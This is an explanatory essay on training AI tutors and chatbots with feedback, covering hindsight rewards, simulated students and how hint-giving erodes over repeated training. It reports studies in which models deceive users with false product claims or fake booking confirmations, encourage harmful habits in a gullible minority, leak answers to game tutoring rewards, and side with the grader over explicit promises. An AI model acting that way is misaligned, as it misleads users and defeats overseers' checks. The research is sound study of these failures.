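Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot for advice. A rating given at the end of the conversation reflects how good the shopper expects the television to be. That expectation comes partly from the chatbot, so a false claim about the resolution can lead to a high rating. The false claim doesn't raise the rating if the shopper finds out what the television can do before rating the advice.

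*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this difference. An immediate rating estimates the user's benefit from what the user believes after the conversation. A hindsight rating estimates it from an outcome that does not depend on what the chatbot said. A model can simulate that outcome, even the chatbot's own underlying model. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot cannot improve its score by persuading the user to believe them.

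In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. Each shopper had three products to choose from. Liang and colleagues scored the real benefit as 0 if the shopper bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 scored 0.8. As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose but the real benefit fell below zero, whereas training on hindsight feedback raised both.

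They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a thumbs-up button would not have distinguished a chatbot that misled people from one that served them well. But the setting was simple. Participants chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared answers, and whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact to check. A student who has just read "x = 17" can't look up whether they will be able to solve the next equation. Liang and colleagues also tested advice on choosing online courses, but not teaching.

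### Scoring a reply by the conversation that follows

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look ahead within the conversation. After each reply, a model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward is an average over such continuations:

reward = task success − length penalty + engagement score

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. An AI judge gives the engagement score, from 0 to 1. Double-turn labelling, described earlier for clarifying questions, applies the same idea to a single exchange.

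In one example, a user wanted a program that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote it at once and guessed that the user wanted lower-case text with common words removed. The trained model first asked how the program should split the text and handle errors. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness scored the finished code higher. The forward-looking reward was higher for the questions, because the program written after them passed every test.

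Wu and colleagues tested the method with 201 crowd workers, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants. Those with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those with the same model before training. A third version, which was only instructed to be proactive, repeated its questions and took longer. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". People may like friction more when it improves something they are working on and can see.

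The study did not test whether anyone became a better writer, and the same reward could make a worse tutor. For mathematics, Wu and colleagues counted a conversation as successful if it ended with the right solution, no matter who found it. If the algebra student sends 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, the reply "x = 17" counts as a success and uses very few words. A hint could score higher than that reply only on engagement. To protect learning, the reward has to depend on a later result that the student produces.

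### Training a tutor on what a simulated student can solve

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded a tutor model for its student's own success. The tutor was Qwen2.5 7B and the student was Llama 3.1 8B. They worked on mathematics problems that the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time without help. In half of the conversations the student began with an attempt, which could be wrong, and in the other half the tutor went first. Each conversation lasted up to 16 turns.

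The student then tried the problem several times with the conversation still in view. Meanwhile, an AI judge read the conversation and checked whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had been helpful, running each check twice. The tutor's reward was

reward = share of the student's attempts that are correct − λ × (1 if any check fails, otherwise 0)

The weight λ sets how much reward a tutor loses for bad teaching. In an invented example, a student always succeeds when the tutor states the answer, and succeeds 60% of the time when the tutor gives hints. With λ = 0, stating the answer earns 1 and hinting earns 0.6. With λ = 0.75, stating the answer earns only 0.25, so hinting is better. But if the problem is so hard that hints work only 10% of the time, stating the answer still earns more, 0.25 against 0.1. A λ between 0 and 1 therefore still favours telling the answer to a student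 who is completely stuck, while with λ above 1, stating the answer always earns less than hinting.

For each problem, the tutor held eight conversations. The training algorithm then made the tutor more likely to repeat what it had said in conversations that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely to repeat what it had said in the rest. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems and used a different AI judge to check for leaks. The teaching score in the table comes from a separate model that estimates how well a reply guides a student.

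| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the answer | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% | 3.2 |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% | 3.6 |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
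| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give the answer away in nine out of ten conversations. Human raters were not involved, so a reward for student success can produce the same habit as a reward for user approval. Raising λ mostly reduced leaks and also reduced the student's success, though not smoothly. The tutor trained with λ = 1 leaked more than the one with λ = 0.75, so small differences along the curve probably mean little.

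Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues conclude that their small tutor nearly matches Google's LearnLM, but their figures only partly support this. LearnLM leaked answers less often and had a higher teaching score, but its simulated student improved far less. The researchers suggest that LearnLM may withhold too much. The improvement measure could also be unfair to LearnLM, because a student who can reread the conversation does best when it contains the answer.

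Tutors with a low penalty also did the student's work without stating the answer, such as by reducing a problem to "2+3=?". Training did little harm to the model's own mathematical ability. One version scored 73.6% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.4% before training. Supervised fine-tuning on accepted conversations lowered the score to 66.0%.

### Testing the student on a new problem

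A school exam doesn't repeat the homework, and students can't bring the tutor's notes. *The Assistance Dilemma*, a later project with some of the same researchers, applies both rules to the simulated student. After a conversation about 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, the test might be 5(x − 2) = 3x + 8. The researchers replace everything the tutor said with the word "hidden", so the student can reread only its own messages. They measure the gain as

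gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

A student who improves from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, half of the possible improvement. If an AI judge finds that the tutor said nothing false and did not give away the solution, the tutor's reward is this gain, reduced if it used too many words. Otherwise, the tutor receives a fixed penalty.

The new test did not by itself stop the tutor from giving answers away, even though the answer to one equation is no use in another. When the researchers removed the judge's two conditions, a 4-billion-parameter tutor gave the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% under the full reward. The student's gain was almost the same (0.23 and 0.25), because this student benefited about equally from working out a solution and from copying one. Giving the solution no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either,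 so training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers ran each version only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The full method also changed how a 27-billion-parameter tutor taught. Requests for the student to justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of its moves, although nothing in the reward mentioned justification, and explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%. On the TutorMoments benchmark, with an ordinary prompt, the trained tutor scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 for supporting students (0.96 against 0.83) and slightly lower for challenging them (0.44 against 0.48). When the prompt described the kind of teaching the benchmark scores highly, the tutor's score for challenge rose to 0.67 and Claude's rose to 0.92.

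The trained tutor also stopped giving students work to do alone. Human tutors gradually withdraw their help over several problems. Each training conversation was longer than the single reply used in ordinary RLHF, but it covered only one problem and ended before the benefits of withdrawing help could appear and be rewarded.

*Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) works on a longer timescale. A small policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses the next topic. A language model then teaches that topic by asking questions, and estimates how well the student has mastered it. This combination did better than fixed rules or a language model alone. It depends on accurate estimates of mastery, because if an estimate were too high, the student would move on too early.

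### Learning to look Socratic

Some developers reward the form of good teaching instead of its result. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Direct Answering*, trained a tutor for Chinese primary-school science with

reward = 0.4 × rise in cognitive level + 0.4 × engagement − 0.2 × directness

For the first term, an AI judge places the child's question and the tutor's reply on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale of thinking from remembering to creating. The rise is the difference between the two levels divided by 5. The engagement term detects rhetorical questions, analogies, extreme language and other features that correlated with follow-up questions on a real platform. Directness is the share of key terms, such as "photosynthesis", that the tutor uses before the child does.

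None of these terms depends on what the child does next. When asked why plants need sunlight, the trained tutor invited the child to imagine a plant left in darkness for a week, which is a sensible start. But "What if the tallest tree on Earth could taste light?" might also score well because it is a striking question with an analogy in it, even though it would teach the child nothing. A tutor could also avoid the directness penalty by explaining photosynthesis in full without naming it.

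Wang and colleagues tested the result with a simulated child on 30 questions. They counted a success if the child stated the target idea within four rounds and the tutor had not used any key terms.

| Version of the tutor | Successes | Tutor used a key term |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| After reinforcement learning with the full reward | 43.3% | 23.3% |
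| After reinforcement learning without the directness penalty | 63.3% | 13.3% |

Surprisingly, the tutor gave away fewer key terms when it wasn't penalised for giving them away. Wang and colleagues think the penalty suppressed scientific vocabulary that the tutor needed for good hints. But there were only 30 questions, and the tutor gave away terms in seven conversations with the penalty and four without it, so chance could explain the difference.

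The rise in successes suggests that better tutoring form can go with better results. But the simulated child was Qwen-plus, a language model that could already explain photosynthesis. It could name the idea because the tutor's question made clear which word was wanted, which an eight-year-old who has never heard the word could not do.

### Rewarding friction in group work

Friction can also help people who are solving a problem together. In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to interrupt a group when its members hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task. They call this conflict a frictive state. The model prompts the group to slow down and look at the evidence again, and it doesn't have to take sides.

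*The Generative Friction Trilogy* (Nath, 2026), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, gives an example from a group working out the weights of coloured blocks. One member is unsure about the green block and assumes each block weighs 10 grams more than the last. A good intervention draws attention to that assumption, while a bad one introduces randomness, and the group gives up reasoning systematically.

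Such interventions are rare in real conversations. In 500 recorded groups solving a logic puzzle with cards, people made an average of 3.46 per group. Nath and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read short stretches of dialogue, describe the disagreement, write possible interventions and score them out of ten. They paired high-scoring interventions with low-scoring ones, which gave 68,618 pairs for the card puzzle. The preferred interventions averaged 8.03 and the others 3.96. Human annotators checked 50 pairs from each of two tasks and broadly agreed about which intervention would better provoke reflection without giving the solution away.

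Training then minimises

loss = (1 − (ΔR + ΔR′) / β)²

ΔR measures how far the model has shifted from the reference policy towards the better intervention and away from the worse one, given the dialogue and the description of the disagreement. ΔR′ measures the same shift given the dialogue alone. The loss is zero when their sum is β, so a larger β requires a larger shift. (Nath and colleagues write β for the inverse of this quantity.) Including the description is meant to tie the intervention to the actual disagreement and keep the model from learning a general habit of asking "Are you sure?"

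GPT-4o, which had written and scored the training data, also judged the results. On the card puzzle, it preferred the trained model's interventions to those of a supervised fine-tuned version 75.7% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a model trained with DPO. Because the same model supplied the training data and the verdicts, this mainly shows that the trained model had learned to produce interventions that GPT-4o rates as thought-provoking. Nath and colleagues did not test the model with live groups. They warn that too much friction could halt a discussion, and suggest limiting how often the model may interrupt or letting it interrupt only when the task is at risk.

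The effect of an intervention depends on the group. In the thesis, Nath models collaborators who may ignore an intervention, reinterpret it or take up only part of it. Friction could speed up agreement on the facts, but even the best interventions failed when collaborators didn't respond suitably. Nath therefore trained the collaborators as well. The developer of a tutoring chatbot can't train the students in this way, and many students skip a chatbot's questions.

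### How simulated students differ from real ones

Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulated students with real ones by having models predict each pupil's messages in about 2,000 online mathematics conversations between human tutors and middle-school pupils. One simulated student was GPT-4.1 with a prompt adapted from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. When the real pupil made a mistake, this simulated student made the same mistake only 2.2% of the time.

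Fine-tuning on real conversations raised this to 8.2% at best. Even a model given a summary of how the pupil behaved reached only 18.7%. Students simulated by prompting also gave too many correct answers and wrote too much and too neatly. Where a real pupil wrote "yes", one simulated pupil thanked the tutor and said which option it would enter.

*The Assistance Dilemma* avoids some of these problems by using a small model that doesn't imitate a child, so its failures are real. Its mistakes may still differ from a child's. A model might make an error in a long calculation, while a twelve-year-old might not understand what a bracket means, and these mistakes call for different help.

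A greater difficulty is that the simulated student doesn't learn. Its parameters stay fixed, and everything it gains from the tutor is in the conversation text. Because it can reread that text, it can't forget. This matters because some study methods, such as self-testing, prove better only after a delay. A reward based on this student measures something closer to performance straight after practice.

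Simulated students, like the simulated users in the work on clarifying questions, never lose patience. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend thoroughly testing a tutor trained this way with real students before using it widely.

### Learners, teachers or test results

Google and the learning platform Eedi ran a trial that shows how learners' judgements, teachers' judgements and test results can differ. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a mathematics question wrong, the platform provided either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. A human tutor wrote the messages in some chats, while in others LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

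The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with at most a tiny change, such as deleting an emoji. They found five factual errors. All five tutors the researchers interviewed praised the model's questions, and some had learned new ways of teaching from them. Yet the most common reason for editing a draft, in 44.3% of cases, was to avoid exasperating the pupil. LearnLM kept questioning pupils about their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to go. A teacher who read only a single message might approve a question that they would delete if they were watching the pupil.

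The pupils' own ratings said little. Those who had chatted with a tutor rated the help 3.9 out of 5, and those who had received prewritten hints rated it 3.6. Only 27 pupils answered the survey, and the margins of error overlap widely. The test results separated the types of help much more clearly:

| Help after a mistake | Corrected the mistake on the next try | Answered the first question on the next topic correctly |
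|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors and LearnLM were about equally good at helping pupils correct a mistake. On the next topic, pupils who had chatted with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those who had chatted with a human tutor alone. The 95% credible interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4, so the advantage is likely but not certain. Pupils answered the question on the next topic soon after the chat, and LearnLM was always supervised, so the trial doesn't show how much pupils remembered later or how well LearnLM would have taught on its own. Eedi announced a follow-up trial in the United States for 2026.

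A larger trial in Sierra Leone let pupils use the AI directly. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and its partner Fab AI, covers 1,763 junior secondary pupils in 48 mathematics classes. Researchers randomly assigned half of the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning, which incorporates LearnLM, in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes continued as usual, according to Google's *Measuring the impact of AI on teaching and learning*. Classes assigned to Guided Learning ended 0.258 standard deviations ahead (p = 0.029). That result counts all pupils in those classes, about 69% of whom used the tool. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and no link between dropping out and the group a pupil was in.

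This is much better evidence of learning than a simulated gain, because real pupils took the test after weeks of lessons. But no class used ordinary Gemini, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from guidance instead of answers. It also tested a finished product rather than a training reward. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues report that LearnLM's training used a mixture of synthetic and human-collected data. Neither trial used the pupils' results to train it.

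Test results are the best main measure for a reward, since learners often misjudge what they have learned and teachers can only predict it. But test results don't cover everything a tutor should do. The tutor in *The Assistance Dilemma* rarely encouraged its student, and its reward gave it no incentive to. Teachers are better placed to set limits on accuracy, tone and pace, and learners can report when they have had enough.

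### The cost of waiting for real results

Training on real test results would take many students. Suppose two versions of a tutor had success rates of 66.2% and 60.7%, as LearnLM and the human tutors did on the next topic. A developer would need about 1,200 tutoring sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A company choosing between two finished tutors could run that many sessions, but reinforcement learning makes such comparisons constantly, between conversations that differ far less. A single pass through the training problems used by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues would take 80,000 conversations.

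A test result also doesn't show which reply deserves the credit. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues give every reply in a conversation the same credit, so a useless question is rewarded when it appears beside a good hint. Over many conversations, useless questions should appear about as often in failures as in successes, and their credit should average out. This works with simulated conversations, which can be generated in large numbers, but much less well with a few hundred real students, who also learn from teachers and textbooks and may get help at home. Wu and colleagues assign credit more precisely by continuing the conversation from each reply, but this requires simulated students because a real student can't go back and hear a different reply.

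A developer could train a tutor on simulated students, then check the reward by testing whether the versions with the highest simulated gains also produce the best exam results among real students. Meta similarly checked its heart reward against real users' reactions. Simulated gains may not distinguish tutors well enough for this check. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, every competent tutor scored between 0.19 and 0.29, and two tutors that handed over the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still scored 0.13 and 0.14.

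## Whether learning-oriented behaviour survives repeated training

A developer who has taught a chatbot to give good hints usually trains it further on programming, safety and user ratings, among other things, and will later replace it with a new model. Whether the chatbot and its replacement still give good hints depends largely on which training the developer repeats.

### Steps, rounds and generations

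Within one training run, the algorithm takes many small steps towards the same reward. Han and colleagues took on the order of 10,000 steps when they trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the standard set-up, the reward model and the reference policy, which is the starting model, stay the same throughout the run. Extra steps therefore move the policy closer to the best balance between reward and drift, and have no further benefit once it reaches that balance.

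A new training round starts with fresh judgements of the latest model's replies. The developer also chooses a reference policy for each round. If the reference is always the original model, the penalty keeps pulling the policy back towards it, but if the reference is the previous round's model, the policy can move a little further from the original each time.

Habits can also pass between model generations, because developers train new models on the outputs of older ones. DeepSeek used R1-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, to seed the reasoning behaviour of its 2025 model R1. According to Lambert's lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek V4 and several other recent models learn from a group of specialist models, each trained in one domain.

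If 10% of the old model's replies to students are hints, a new model that imitates it faithfully will also give hints about 10% of the time. That share changes when the developer copies only the replies with the highest reward, or releases whichever candidate does best in an A/B test. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes this kind of selection among copies of one model. A training loop can carry the copies that earned a reward into the next round and drop the rest, and a customer can give the next job to the copy that finished the last one. Some test environments automatically check only whether the task is complete, so a tutor that left the last step to the student would fail every time.

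### How a mild preference compounds

In the earlier example, raters preferred the direct answer in 70% of comparisons. One round of training at β = 1 multiplied the odds of withholding by 3/7, which reduced the share of withheld answers from 20% to 9.7%.

Suppose the developer runs more rounds, the raters' preference stays the same, and each round's result becomes the next reference policy. Every round then multiplies the odds by 3/7 again. After n rounds,

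odds of withholding = (0.2 / 0.8) × (3/7)ⁿ

The last column of the table assumes that each new batch of feedback contains 10,000 comparisons between two randomly sampled replies. It shows how many of those comparisons are between a hint and a direct answer when the reference policy moves.

| Rounds completed | Share withheld, reference policy moves | Share withheld, reference policy fixed | Comparisons of a hint with an answer |
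|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 3,200 |
| 1 | 9.7% | 9.7% | 1,750 |
| 2 | 4.4% | 9.7% | 840 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 9.7% | 380 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 9.7% | 170 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.7% | 70 |

Three rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 3, which also left 1.9%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but nothing limits the total movement.

With a fixed reference policy and a fixed reward, the decline stops after the first round. The solution in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* depends only on the reference policy, the reward and β, not on where training starts. A developer who repeats the optimisation therefore gets the same policy again.

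Real training rounds are less regular. Developers change the prompts, the raters' guidelines and the mix of rewards, and people's preferences may change. Someone who has received only instant answers for a year might find a hint irritating, or might have noticed that they can no longer solve equations.

### Why a rare behaviour is hard to bring back

In theory, the decline is reversible. If raters began preferring hints 70% of the time after the fifth round, five more rounds would restore the original 20%. But the first of those rounds would raise the share only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

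A developer might also fail to notice that raters had changed their minds, since only about 70 of the 10,000 comparisons would pair a hint with an answer. Hints would be similarly scarce in reinforcement learning. In the tutoring experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, the algorithm compared eight conversations about each problem. If an algorithm compared eight single replies to each prompt in the same way, at least one would withhold the answer on 83% of prompts before the first round, but on only 3% after the fifth. It would have no hint to reinforce on the other prompts.

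*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that, in training generally, what a model tries determines which behaviours the reward function evaluates. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses the phrase "rich-get-richer dynamics" and emphasises the properties a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning begins. On this view, a developer who wants a model to give hints should establish that behaviour before heavy reinforcement learning, so that the algorithm can find and reinforce it.

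A model that rarely gives hints may still be able to give them. Instructions alone made several leading models much better tutors on the TutorMoments benchmark, and Sonkar and colleagues trained small models to favour hints, using supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on tutoring conversations. A developer can therefore bring hints back with training examples and preference pairs, which is much more likely to work than waiting for user ratings to restore them.

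### The limits of research on over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic study of optimising too far in a single run. Human ratings of a huge number of replies would have cost too much, so the study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as its measure of true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The study then optimised replies for the score of one smaller model and tracked the scores the original model gave them.

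The original's score rose at first, then fell, even as the imitator's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that these curves fitted the original's score well:

- reinforcement learning: score = d × (a − b × ln d)
- best-of-N selection: score = d × (a − b × d)

The constants a and b depend on the imitator's size and how much data it learned from, among other things. If the curves still hold at larger distances, best-of-N selection loses all its gains at twice the distance where the score peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 2.7 times that distance.

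More comparisons and larger reward models improved the results, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the effect of data quantity. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, in that it kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the true score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

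Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimisation curve from reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as length. That could count against hints, which are usually shorter than full solutions.

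The 2022 experiment's main limitation for tutoring is that it measured "true quality" with the original reward model, which came from InstructGPT and had learned from people's comparisons of replies, not from later test results. If people prefer "x = 17" to a hint, both the original and its imitator can score the answer higher, and hints can disappear while both scores rise. Stopping training when the original's score peaks preserves what raters like, which may not be what the student needs for a later test.

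### Repeated training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of training a model over many rounds, with fresh feedback in each. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked with simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which is similar to DPO but uses ratings of single replies instead of comparisons between pairs. The updated model held the next round of conversations.

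The users wanted support for a harmful habit, help with a booking, advice on a risky decision or answers to political questions. The starting model had already had safety training and behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky decisions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

The bookings are the closest case to friction. The booking tool always returned an error that users could not see. Users needed to know about the error, but they tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it, so repeated training taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York.

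In another version, most users rewarded sound advice about their habits, while a minority rewarded encouragement of harmful ones. Background information implied that this minority was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This would raise the average rate of harmful replies across all users by at most two percentage points.

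Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Adding tutoring examples to a general training mix could fail as the safety examples did, raising scores on a tutoring benchmark without changing what most students receive.

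The experiment did not include tutoring, and its simulated users were designed to reward bad behaviour, so it can't show how often real people would do so. It does show that a few rounds of training can undo a well-established habit when the feedback discourages it. A general chatbot's habit of giving hints is probably weaker than its safety training.

A chatbot that can pick out 2% of users might also learn which students dislike hints. It could then ask keen students questions and give impatient ones the answers, even though some of the impatient students may need the practice more. The average hint rate would not show this difference in treatment.

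The experiment also gives some hope that training can bring back rare behaviours. The harmful replies were nearly absent at the start, but training still found them through random sampling. Williams and colleagues suggest that the method may be good at detecting how small changes in a reply increase the reward. Hints might return in the same way if students slightly preferred a solution missing its last line to a complete one, and then one missing its last two lines. This gradual path would not exist if students disliked every reply short of a full solution.

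### Later in training, more attention to the grader

More training steps within a single run can also change why a model behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) examined checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They tested how far the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

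Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies were then given a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
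|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 other coding evaluations, the model's average tendency to side with the grader also rose during the run, though more on some than on others. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties' preferences against each other, such as those of users and developers. Training had thus mainly made the model more sensitive to the grader.

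A tutor with the same tendency might follow a school's hints-only rule when it expected a grader to reward hints, and give away the answer when it expected a grader to check for x = 17. It could then do well on a tutoring test but serve students badly. But breaking a promise in a programming task is very different from helping with homework. Højmark and colleagues note that in ordinary chat a model may go by what satisfies users, and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

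### Which traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind these changes. The measurements are meant to give researchers a shared basis for testing arguments that are still mostly qualitative.

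*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model of such changes, illustrates how a trait could spread. In each environment, the model's average reward is

p × (average reward with the trait) + (1 − p) × (average reward without it)

where p is how often the model shows the trait. A trait that earns more than its alternative tends to spread. If it also carries over between environments, success in one makes it more common in the others, whereas a skill that works in only one environment gets no such help. In the simulations, a trait that was rarer at the start needed a greater variety of environments before it took over. The post warns against taking the details seriously until someone has tested them on language models.

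The post's main example is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to earn reward, but the argument also applies to the habit of finishing the user's task. This habit earns reward in mathematics, programming and looking things up, while a hint earns reward only when someone is trying to learn. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for agents now covers about a million environments, and that reinforcement learning as a whole uses more computation than pretraining. If few of those environments involve a learner, finishing the task gets far more reinforcement than giving hints.

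Whether training a model to finish programming jobs changes how it teaches depends on how well it distinguishes the two situations. A model could learn to finish every programming job and still hold back answers with a student, just as people who are quick at their own work can be patient teachers.

### Conditions that would preserve hints

Hints can survive repeated training without special protection if raters prefer them when someone is learning and the model can recognise those conversations. Suppose a student is practising in one conversation in ten, and raters prefer the hint 70% of the time in those conversations and the direct answer 70% of the time in the rest. The model starts by withholding 20% of answers in both situations, and the model trained in each round becomes the reference policy for the next.

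If the reward model and the chatbot can distinguish students who are practising from everyone else, five rounds of training at β = 1 raise the rate of withheld answers to 95% for those students and reduce it to 0.4% for everyone else. If they can't, the combined ratings favour direct answers by 66% to 34%, and the rate of withheld answers falls to 0.9% for everyone.

*Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* draws a similar distinction for training that alternates between objectives. The model may develop separate policies for the training environments or keep changing strategy, depending partly on how easily it can tell the environments apart. The situation is clear if a student writes "I'm practising for Friday", but not if they paste in only the equation.

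If raters' preference for answers reverses in tutoring, repeated training would preserve hints, but it would also turn a majority preference into something close to a fixed rule. In three comparisons out of ten, raters preferred the answer for practising students, perhaps because the student needed a worked example. After five rounds, those students would almost always get a hint instead.

A separate reward for good tutoring gives the developer more control. The correction of 0.85 from the earlier example would have to be applied in every round, and errors in it would accumulate. If the correction were only 0.75, the share of withheld answers would fall from 20% to about 13% after five rounds.

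Encouraging evidence suggests that a small amount of training in beneficial traits can have a broad effect. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in fields such as health, law and education. The reward for these conversations favoured 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness about uncertainty and concern for human agency. On 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, health advice and similar qualities, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training.

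They then trained a model on the same 5% of conversations with a general reward for helpfulness and following instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for traits improved on seven. This suggests that a developer who wants to preserve hints may achieve little by adding more conversations with students unless the reward for them changes too.

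None of the 53 tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues describe measured whether a tutor withheld an answer at the right time. As a side effect, the training raised refusals in everyday conversations from 1.5% to 2.7%. Rewarding hints might similarly lead the model to give hints to people who only want to convert miles to kilometres.

A fixed reference policy is simpler, but it also limits improvement on tasks other than tutoring. A developer could instead keep the old reference only for conversations with students. This would help only if that reference already tutored well, and the developer would have to choose another for a new base model. If a company trains its final model on the outputs of specialist models, one specialist could be a tutor, and the final model would learn the tutor's habits from its conversations with students.

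The developer could also refuse to release a model that tutors worse than the last one. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when users liked the model. Whether such a rule protects tutoring depends on what the test measures. Han and colleagues suggest blocking models with a lower predicted rate of hearts, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. If students seldom send hearts for hints, that rule could block a model that tutors better.

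Each release should also be compared with the original hint rate, which would catch a gradual decline. If the rule instead allowed each model to give a tenth fewer hints than its predecessor, five releases in a row could pass while the hint rate fell from 20% to about 12%.

### Measuring the change across releases

Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared several released models on seven of their traits. The overall scores of OpenAI's models rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The truthfulness part of the score includes correcting unsupported claims, so it partly reflects whether models still disagree with users. The rise is evidence against a general decline in learning-oriented behaviour, as are the earlier comparisons in which newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. Neither result shows whether models gave fewer hints or asked fewer useful questions,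 which could have happened while truthfulness improved.

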